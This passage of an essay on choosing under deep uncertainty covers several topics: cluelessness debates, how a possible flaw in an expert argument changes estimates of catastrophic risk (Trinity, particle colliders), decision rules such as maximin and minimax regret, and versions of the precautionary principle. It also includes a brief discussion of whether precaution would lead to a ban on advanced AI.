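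Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected to the requirement that every estimate agree, because a single differing estimate can prevent an otherwise clear verdict. He proposed degrees of preference instead. Clifton worried that the limits of the ranges are too vague for anyone to calculate those degrees.

Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, asks where best guesses stop being trustworthy. He describes a train that runs from imaginary choices to real ones. At one end, passengers decide whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Further along, they decide whether to persuade the US government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously, which could backfire by making it more willing to retaliate against Russia. Passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary, but nobody can say at which station. A reader objected that the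 button is an easy case only because its description includes its consequences. DiGiovanni draws the line where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

A line can exist even if it is vague, and Buhler doesn't offer a real decision that clearly falls on the safe side of it. But since DiGiovanni's conclusion covers practically every choice people face, he has to show that all of them fall on the other side. Greaves's everyday examples make this harder to show. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children can also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people decide without thinking their judgement is worthless. DiGiovanni would say that such goals are local and that the evidence about them is good enough.

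The other second prize went to an author writing as Impartial Partially, who questioned what impartiality requires. DiGiovanni takes it to mean adding up the consequences for everyone. It could also mean *bottom-up bracketing*, which is asking which action is better for each person separately and setting aside those for whom nobody can tell. A child who would sleep under a donated bednet clearly benefits, so if nobody can say whether any other particular person would gain or lose, donating is better. DiGiovanni found the essay persuasive on where moral reasons come from, but doubted that the method would settle many real choices. To him, donating seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so they can't all be set aside.

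### Reasons that survive the argument

Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, considers a more practical response: if DiGiovanni is right, there is no good reason to do one thing over another, so we may as well assume that he is wrong. DiGiovanni had already replied that someone who accepts his argument can act on other kinds of reasons, such as rules against dishonesty and virtues like compassion.

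It may be hard to keep consequences out of these other reasons. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes one of the judges, who pointed out that on any plausible moral view, it is better to save two drowning children than one, all else being equal. Anyone who holds such a view has to explain why the number of children counts but the unknown effects of their descendants don't.

One explanation is that duties to particular people limit whose prospects matter. A doctor has to consider what a drug might do to her patient, but not how it will affect the population in a thousand years. She may still be unaware of some side effects, and the patient can complain if she didn't look for them. A factory owner who pollutes a neighbour's well can't excuse himself by saying that nobody knows whether it will turn out for the best in the long run.

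## When the risk assessment itself may be wrong

Suppose an expert report puts the chance that an action will cause a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that readers shouldn't simply adopt this figure, because the experts may have made a mistake.

One in a billion is the probability of the catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be "the argument is sound". P(X | A) means the probability of X given A, and the overall probability is:

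P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks solid, so the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand. Suppose also that if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then:

0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001  
0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001  
0.000000001 + 0.000001 = 0.000001001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the experts are wrong. Treating their figure like the odds at a roulette table is the mistake Hansson called the "tuxedo syndrome" and later the "tuxedo fallacy".

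A flaw could also mean that the danger is smaller than the experts think, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. If the experts had said 10 per cent, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would hardly have mattered. The correction is also only worth making when the stakes are high, since nobody needs to worry about an extra one in a million chance of a house fire.

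### How often experts are wrong

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw partly from how often journals retract papers. A study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. By the study's estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, and physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who know that a mistake can kill, get the dose of a drug wrong roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

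An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody then knew that radioactivity warms the planet from inside, and its true age is about 4.5 billion years.

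Kelvin and the bomb's designers both allowed for some error, but not nearly enough. This is common even in careful measurement. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared older measurements of physical constants with later values and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is about 299,792, so his error was four times his stated margin. Physicists could find such errors by measuring again, but nobody can check a one-in-a-billion estimate of the end of the world that way.

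### If the argument fails

None of this evidence shows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, as when a child gives a faulty proof that 97 is prime. The example above simply assumed that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw was one in a thousand, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. The next table keeps the chance of a flaw itself at one in a thousand.

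| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed. They use the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, to show how low this probability might have to be. Suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues think it would be too bold to assume this without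 further argument.

But it would also be bold to assume that the chance is higher than 0.15 per cent. If an argument for safety fails, people should go back to what they had reason to believe without it, which depends on how plausible the danger was. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so a flaw in a proof that it is safe is no reason to worry. Ord and colleagues add that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out, much like the stories about the old lady's unborn dictator. A collider is different because physicists have described ways it might cause a disaster, but each requires several unlikely things to be true.

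The formula is therefore better at showing that an estimate is too confident than at supplying a better one. It also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the paper's argument is wrong and the experts' estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is right, the average is still about one in ten million.

### Igniting the atmosphere

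At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released could make more fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer decided experiments would be needed to rule it out.

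When the first bomb was tested in July 1945, in the Trinity test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke say that igniting the atmosphere therefore could not be considered impossible. The physicists did have calculations, and Time's *The Work of Many Men* credits Emil Konopinski with settling the question at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had been completely certain before the test that ignition would not happen. Teller was less sure. He wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

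The surviving report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dates from August 1946, more than a year after Trinity. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, and found that the loss was always greater. To make up for missing measurements, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, and in one version of the calculation they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. But they acknowledged a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, in effect a catch-all. They ended by calling for more work, citing the "complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

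Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes that sentence as a doubt the project ignored when it went ahead with the test. But the sentence had not been written at the time of the test, and it is unclear how closely the 1946 report follows the earlier calculations. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory finally measured the reactions and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed.

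The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever". Even if Bethe was right about the physics, his zero was the probability of disaster assuming that his reasoning was sound. In July 1945 he had good reasons to think it was, but he had no measurements of the key reaction to check it against.

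### Particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and critics have worried about three ways this might end the world. The collisions might make a black hole that swallows the Earth. They might make a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Or they might set off *vacuum decay*, in which a bubble of space in a lower energy state spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path.

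Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York State, the laboratory asked a panel of physicists to assess these scenarios. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the panel declared a strangelet disaster "firmly excluded" by theory. It also relied on evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can produce.

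In 1999 the physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used cosmic rays to put the risk from strangelets at less than two in a billion per year of running RHIC. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the physicists' argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the physicists' upper limit for the risk.

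People also misunderstood what the bound meant. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Dar and his co-authors thought RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But at a risk of two in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63 per cent.

The LHC's first safety report, in 2003, argued that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once by giving off *Hawking radiation*. Most physicists believe in Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it from a black hole, and some physicists hoped to use the LHC to test the theory. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how a second report relied mainly on cosmic rays instead. That report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculates that cosmic rays hitting the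 Earth have already caused as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes would.

The comparison is incomplete because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues give two responses. Most black holes made by cosmic rays would carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth or the Sun. Any that somehow became neutral would still stop inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, because these stars are extremely dense. If such black holes were dangerous, they should have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

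This argument works even if the theory of Hawking radiation is wrong, but it relies on other physics, such as estimates of how fast a black hole would consume a star. A disaster would now require several arguments to fail, which is much less likely than one failing. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In practice the flaws are seldom fully independent, since the people who make the arguments may share blind spots.

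Ord and colleagues praise this use of successive arguments, but they do not think the second report should settle the question. The report claimed that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The collider may well be perfectly safe, but people make arithmetic errors far more often than that, so a figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ can't express how sure anyone should be of its safety.

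### Why survival is weak evidence

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a hazard that kills everyone, unlike a railway accident, leaves nobody to record it. If there were a million inhabited planets and a hazard destroyed half of those remaining every century, about a thousand would be left after a thousand years. The people on each of them could look back on a perfect safety record.

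Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, call this an *observation selection effect*. Our survival doesn't rule out that the average region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and that we have just been very lucky. According to Ord and colleagues, RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed this gap in its safety case.

We can avoid the problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the other planets has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. The white dwarfs in the LHC report are good evidence for the same reason.

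This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles often wiped out regions of space, few regions would last long enough to form a planet so late, and most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. They conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven report, natural collisions would cause these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year.

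In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected to the original version of this argument. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed, so planets that form late are as likely to survive their first few billion years as planets that form early. The Earth's late formation is therefore not evidence of how likely those dangers are. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

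Kent also criticizes the factor of 1,000. He says the factor is only 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, which would raise the limit to one in 10 billion per year. The Brookhaven panel thought those assumptions unlikely, but nobody had shown that their chance of being true was much smaller than one in a trillion. As with the one in a billion report, the final figure leaves out the chance that one of the steps used to reach it is wrong.

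### The view from outside

A physicist can follow Kent's dispute with Tegmark and Bostrom and form an opinion, but most of the people who would die in the same disaster can't. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) argues that for someone who isn't an expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be "a dominant part of the risk". People who worry more than the experts do may therefore be allowing for that possibility, and have not necessarily misunderstood the probabilities.

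Experts' confidence in a risk assessment may be reasonable for ordinary purposes but not enough when lives are at stake. Hansson imagines carefully checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, but if somebody pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would say no.

Outsiders also have to consider who checked the risk. Four of the five people who wrote the second LHC report worked at CERN, the laboratory that was building the collider and had commissioned the report. People who hope for a particular answer are more likely to miss mistakes that favour it, although this doesn't make the report's physics wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend that two teams criticise each other's work over several rounds, with one assessing the risk as objectively as it can and the other arguing that the danger is real. Kent had also called for a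 devil's advocate, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He thought even a one in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

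## Rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

Experts who can't agree on one probability can sometimes agree on a range. Suppose a regulator can approve a new pesticide everywhere, allow a small trial that she can stop and reverse, or refuse it. Her advisers put the chance that the pesticide is harmful between 0.01 and 0.2, and they can't narrow the range. The values in the table are illustrative.

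| | Pesticide is benign | Pesticide is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve everywhere** | 10 | −100 |
| **Small trial** | 4 | −8 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of harm were 0.05, approval would have an expected value of 4.5 and the trial 3.4, so she would approve. At 0.1, approval would have an expected value of −1 and the trial 2.8. The two options have equal expected value at about 0.06, which is inside the range, so she can't choose by expected value alone. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which give different answers.

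### Four rules and one table

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for approval, −8 for the trial and 0 for refusal, so she refuses. The rule is attractive when she knows little else, because she only has to rank the outcomes. But she also has to ignore whatever she knows about probabilities, so she would turn down the trial even if the chance of losing 8 were one in a billion. The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice but accepted that it is not a suitable guide in general (Mandle 2015, *Maximin rule of choice*).

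A less drastic rule is to compare *worst-case expected values*. She calculates each option's expected value at the least favourable probability in the range, which here is 0.2:

Approve: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12  
Trial: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−8) = 1.6  
Refuse: 0

She therefore runs the trial. To use this rule, she needs numerical values for the outcomes and a range she trusts. Only the top of the range affects the result, so whoever sets it has a lot of influence. If her advisers had set the top above one in three, she would have refused.

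*Minimax regret* doesn't require any probabilities. Someone deciding what to do about a pesticide may not know how likely it is to be harmful. Her regret is the gap between the outcome she gets and the best one she could have had if she had known whether the pesticide was harmful. Under this rule, she chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
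|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve everywhere** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Small trial** | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| **Refuse** | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The trial ranks first again, but only because approval is an option. Suppose the law forbids approving a new pesticide everywhere at once. The best result if the pesticide is benign is now 4, so her largest regret from refusing falls to 4, while her largest regret from the trial is still 8. She should then refuse, even though she has only lost an option she wasn't going to choose. This violates the requirement that an acceptable option stay acceptable when others are removed, which Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes as perhaps the most central requirement in the theory of choice.

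The last rule, *maximality*, is the one DiGiovanni applied to charitable donations. Under this rule, she rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The trial is worth between 1.6 and 3.88, always more than the 0 she gets by refusing, so she rejects refusal. Approval is worth between −12 and 8.9. It is better than the trial at one end of the probability range and worse at the other, so she is left with both options.

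*E-admissibility*, a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, is stricter than maximality. It keeps only the options that rank first at some probability in the range. The two rules give the same result for the pesticide but differ over Elliott Thornley's three charities. If tossing a coin isn't an option, maximality keeps charity C, which scored 4 on both estimates, because neither rival beats it on both, but E-admissibility excludes it because it never ranks first.

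Levi and others add a second rule for choosing among the options that remain, and Stewart suggests that precaution may belong in this second rule. If the regulator applies E-admissibility first and then maximin, she runs the trial, because its worst outcome, −8, is better than −100. If she started with maximin, she would refuse. The order matters because E-admissibility removes options that are too cautious on every estimate.

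All four rules depend on the table being complete. Under maximin, for example, the regulator compares only the worst outcomes that somebody has thought of. If she adds a "??" column for harms nobody has named, she can't say which option has the worst outcome unless she judges that the unknown harms are worse under one of them.

### When a trial fails

A good trial limits the damage and also shows whether there is any danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports a similar view from Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution. He wants precautions to both protect people and produce evidence. The more evidence a precaution is likely to produce, the weaker the signs of danger needed to justify it.

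The regulator's trial does well in the table because its worst outcome is only −8, which assumes she can reverse the harm. If the pesticide wiped out an insect that lives only near the trial farms, ending the trial would not bring the insect back. Suppose the harm from the trial were as bad as the harm from full approval, −100. She would then refuse under maximin, worst-case expected value and minimax regret. Under maximality she would reject the trial, since approval would do more good and no more harm. Trials of anything that breeds are likely to raise this problem. The first release of cane toads was small, but the toads spread well beyond the release sites.

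A trial can also end before the harm appears. A two-year trial cannot reveal a disease that takes twenty years to develop, so a clean result would give no reassurance about it. The next table starts from the most pessimistic estimate, a 0.2 chance of harm, and shows what the regulator's estimate should be after a trial that finds no harm.

| Chance that the trial would reveal the harm | Chance of harm after a clean trial | Expected value of approving everywhere |
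|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −2.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −12 |

If the trial would miss half of all harmful pesticides, a clean result still doesn't justify approval on this estimate. Running the trial may leave her worse off if she takes the result as proof of safety. The first column is also hard to fill in for a harm that nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what to measure or how long to wait.

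Some harms are too rare to detect even if they appear in time. Hansson points out that studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is at least about 10 per cent. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as lung cancer or heart disease is roughly 1 in 10. A substance could raise that risk by 1 percentage point, killing one exposed person in 100, without any study showing it. The risks people propose to ignore are usually no larger than 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Toxicologists partly allow for such gaps by taking a dose that did no visible harm to animals and dividing it, traditionally by 100, to set the limit for humans.

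Engineers may build a bridge to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such safety margins also protect against dangers that nobody can assign a probability to. So does removing a hazard altogether. A factory that replaces a flammable chemical with a nonflammable one no longer has to think of everything that might cause a spark.

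Before car makers introduced air bags widely around 1990, they tested them in the laboratory with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people. Engineers then studied real accidents and made the bags much safer. In effect, the public took part in the last stage of the trial. This turned out tolerably well because most injuries were minor, investigators could trace them to the bags, and the makers could change the design.

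### From Rio to Wingspread

A *precautionary principle* is any rule that calls for protective action before a serious harm has been shown to be probable. Regulators who wait for proof may act too late. For years officials disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time somebody had, severe harm often could no longer be prevented.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a modest demand, since a regulator can't approve a pesticide merely because its harm is unproven but may approve it for other reasons, such as the disadvantages of going without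 it.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy-makers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causes are not fully established. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead and requires an open decision that involves the people affected and considers every alternative, including doing nothing. Under this version, the sugar industry's researchers would have had to study the cane toad's effects on wildlife before releasing it.

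Critics have complained that nobody can prove that anything is completely safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misunderstanding, because the burden of proof is to meet a set standard of evidence, which can be well short of certainty. But neither declaration specifies that standard. If it is low, the Wingspread version requires little more than good practice, and if it is high enough, no new product could pass.

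In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact principle. He would use maximin, but only under four conditions, which he adapted from Rawls:

1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes she considers are realistic.

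In the regulator's case, approval and the trial differ on the third condition. A loss of 100 may well be unacceptable, but a loss of 8 probably isn't, so Gardiner's principle gives her no reason to refuse the trial. The second condition is harder to judge, because a farmer losing her crop to insects will care about gains that the regulator thinks she can do without.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. It fits the second and third conditions well but the first badly, since insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. This suggests that people buy insurance because they dislike the risk of a ruinous loss, whether or not anyone knows the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) similarly argues that a dislike of risk is a better basis for precaution in general than a dislike of unknown probabilities. On that view, precaution may still be needed even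 with better statistics. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's principle captures what precautionary practices have in common.

The philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle leaves more to be decided case by case. It justifies a precaution when there is a specified amount of evidence for a specified kind of harm, and the precaution, harm and evidence must be *proportional* to one another. One requirement of proportionality is consistency, which means that the rule that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. If "it could conceivably cause a famine" were enough to ban a pesticide, it would also be enough to forbid the ban, because crops might fail without the pesticide. To avoid such contradictions, Steel fixes the level of safety first and then uses the weakest standard of evidence that doesn't produce them.

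Steel's second requirement, efficiency, is to choose the least costly of the precautions that pass. If the regulator aims to avoid any loss greater than 20, both refusal and the trial achieve this. The trial costs less if she counts the benefits she would give up by refusing, so his principle favours it.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. If regulators must act against every possible risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost, they must also act against the risks created by their own regulations. For example, if allowing a pesticide and banning it both carried risks, they could do neither. Weaker versions avoid this problem, but Sunstein thinks they are trivial, because everyone already agrees that regulators don't need to be certain of harm before they act.

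People have repeatedly used the lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, as they did with asbestos, which counts against the second half of this argument. The first half applies only to a principle that any risk can trigger, and most versions require a serious threat. Defenders add that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. That is a fair reply about the cane toads, since the growers could have gone on losing some sugar to the beetles. It is less convincing about geoengineering, where doing nothing also exposes people to serious danger.

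In a smaller example of this kind from Hansson, a lake seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover by itself or die anyway. The chemical would certainly harm land animals that drink from the lake. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

| | Only the chemical can save it | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
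|---|---|---|---|
| **Add the chemical** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the right choice is to do nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Under minimax regret, it is to add the chemical, because the largest regret is then 5 instead of 7. So a precautionary rule need not lead to paralysis when every option is dangerous, provided that it compares the dangers instead of forbidding every dangerous option. But a general call for caution doesn't settle whether to follow Hansson, who regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice, or Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, who defend minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

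### Does it conflict with rational choice?

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the principle can reasonably be applied to decisions that may be fatal. The first of the two theorems he proved concerns a version with two parts: an option is worse if it is more likely to be fatal, and two options are equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. If two drugs each kill one patient in 1,000, but one cures nearly everyone else and the other hardly anyone, the second part implies that they are equally good, which is absurd. A defender can drop that part and let other considerations decide between the drugs, as Stewart acknowledges.

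Peterson's second theorem, which is harder to answer, concerns a weaker version of the precautionary principle. This version rejects an option only if it is substantially more likely to be fatal than another, the chance of death isn't negligible and the fatal outcomes are equally bad. He showed that it conflicts with the idea that a better chance of something good can make up for some extra chance of death. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?* (2017) that Peterson was assuming what his opponents deny, because if a catastrophe can't be measured on the same scale as ordinary benefits, no benefit can exactly make up for it.

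Stewart then proved a similar result without assuming a common scale. He assumes only that, in at least one pair of options, the substantially more dangerous one is acceptable. This is hard to deny. A patient in constant pain may reasonably choose an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of killing her over a drug with a 1 in 1,000 chance, if the operation is much more likely to cure her. Anyone who agrees has to accept that the principle has exceptions. But the patient is risking only her own life, so the example doesn't show that a government may make the same trade on behalf of millions of people.

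Randall replies that Peterson assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and compare their probabilities. Those are ideal conditions for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and precaution is for cases where they don't hold. Stewart weakens some of these assumptions, but he doubts that the precautionary principle has any interesting use unless somebody can specify the outcomes at least roughly. He has a point, because a regulator can't take precautions against everything that might happen. But she can still leave a safety margin or choose a reversible option.

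### Can any fantasy block an action?

Another worry is that anyone could block any action by inventing a disaster. Hopster answers that a danger must be minimally plausible before it warrants precautions. Other philosophers agree, and Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". It is difficult to apply to unprecedented dangers, for which there may be little evidence either way.

Hansson has proposed a way to sort such cases. He is concerned with *mere possibility* arguments, where the only thing anyone can say for a danger is that it might happen. The first step is to look for an opposite possibility that is just as credible. If there is one, the two cancel out. If there isn't, he looks for four features that make an unknown danger worth taking seriously:

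- *asymmetry*, meaning that one option leaves much more unknown than the others
- *novelty*
- effects that have no clear limit in space or time
- interference with a complex system, such as an ecosystem

Suppose a town council plans to repaint the lines in a car park, and a resident objects that this might somehow start an epidemic. Leaving the lines alone might start one too, and nobody can give a reason to think either is more likely. None of the four features is present. Councils have painted car parks for decades, and the effects stay in the car park and wear off. The council can ignore the objection without working out a probability.

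Suppose somebody in 1935 had objected that releasing the cane toads might do some unknown harm to Australian wildlife. The opposite possibility, that keeping the toads out would do some unknown harm, is much less credible, since the wildlife had always lived without them. Releasing the toads also left far more unknown, because they were new to the continent, could breed and spread without limit, and would eat and poison other animals in a complex ecosystem.

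The cactus moth would also have shown all four features, yet it was a great success in Australia. So Hansson's test identifies worries that deserve investigation, but not which of them will come true. The entomologists investigated their worry by testing the moth on other plants, and the physicists' cosmic-ray argument suggested that particle colliders were less novel than they seemed.

The first step also faces DiGiovanni's objection that people are poor judges of whether two unknown possibilities balance. This matters little for the car park, but it could matter in an intermediate case, where the argument for one side is slightly more plausible than the argument for the other. Hansson's four features help here because people can often check them without knowing what the harm would be.

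### One decision or many

Someone also has to decide what counts as a single decision. A regulator who considers fifty pesticides one at a time might reasonably approve each of them, yet be alarmed by their total effect on the soil. This choice matters in a recent exchange about artificial intelligence. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne classify the ways humanity might survive the development of extremely powerful AI, including a ban. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, doubts that precaution would lead to a ban.

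Vredenburgh's reason is that each new system may add very little risk and bring real benefits, so a precautionary regulator would allow it. Together, the same systems might be dangerous enough to forbid. If each one adds an independent 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the regulator will accept no more than 5 per cent in total, the combined chance passes that limit with the 52nd system. Vredenburgh adds that real thresholds are usually vague, so one more system never seems to make the difference. She compares this with banks that gradually ran down their reserves before a financial crisis. The banking system looked sound until it was too weak to withstand a shock.

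Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a description of politics, and add that a ban in Europe would have little effect if the United States and China carried on. They argue that an ideal regulator would do better because she would take into account that each year of development makes development the next year more likely. At some point the accumulated risk would exceed her limit, even if she found it hard to tell when.

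The first part of their answer is convincing and applies to other technologies too. The second part is less useful to a regulator, who has to know when to stop granting approvals. She could set a limit in advance, as governments do with speed limits, and accept that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Each approval would then use up part of a total allowance, although she would still need a way to estimate how much.

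In the same exchange, Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI becomes harder to get rid of as people use it more widely. This is a problem for staged trials, because a series of small steps, each reversible when taken, can end in a situation that nobody can reverse. A regulator who relies on being able to stop therefore has to keep checking that stopping is still possible.

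## Why unprecedented dangers sound like science fiction

A regulator won't apply Hansson's test for mere possibilities to a warning she has already dismissed as absurd. People often laugh at warnings about things that have never happened, because the warnings sound like the plot of a film. Psychologists have found several habits of thought that could lead people to dismiss real dangers this way, but also that a good story can make an unlikely danger seem likely.

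### Missing causes

Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that branch into the ways something can go wrong, to estimate how often a system will fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Students saw a tree for a car that won't start and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Some students saw only three of the named branches. The experimenters told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

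Students with the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "all other problems" and another 39 per cent to the starting system, ignition and mischief. So students whose tree lacked those three branches should have attributed about 46.8 per cent to "all other problems". They attributed 14 per cent to it and divided most of the rest among the causes their tree listed.

| Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected from the full tree |
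|---|---|---|
| Starting, ignition, mischief (students) | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel, engine (students) | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Starting, ignition, mischief (mechanics) | 21.5% | 44.1% |

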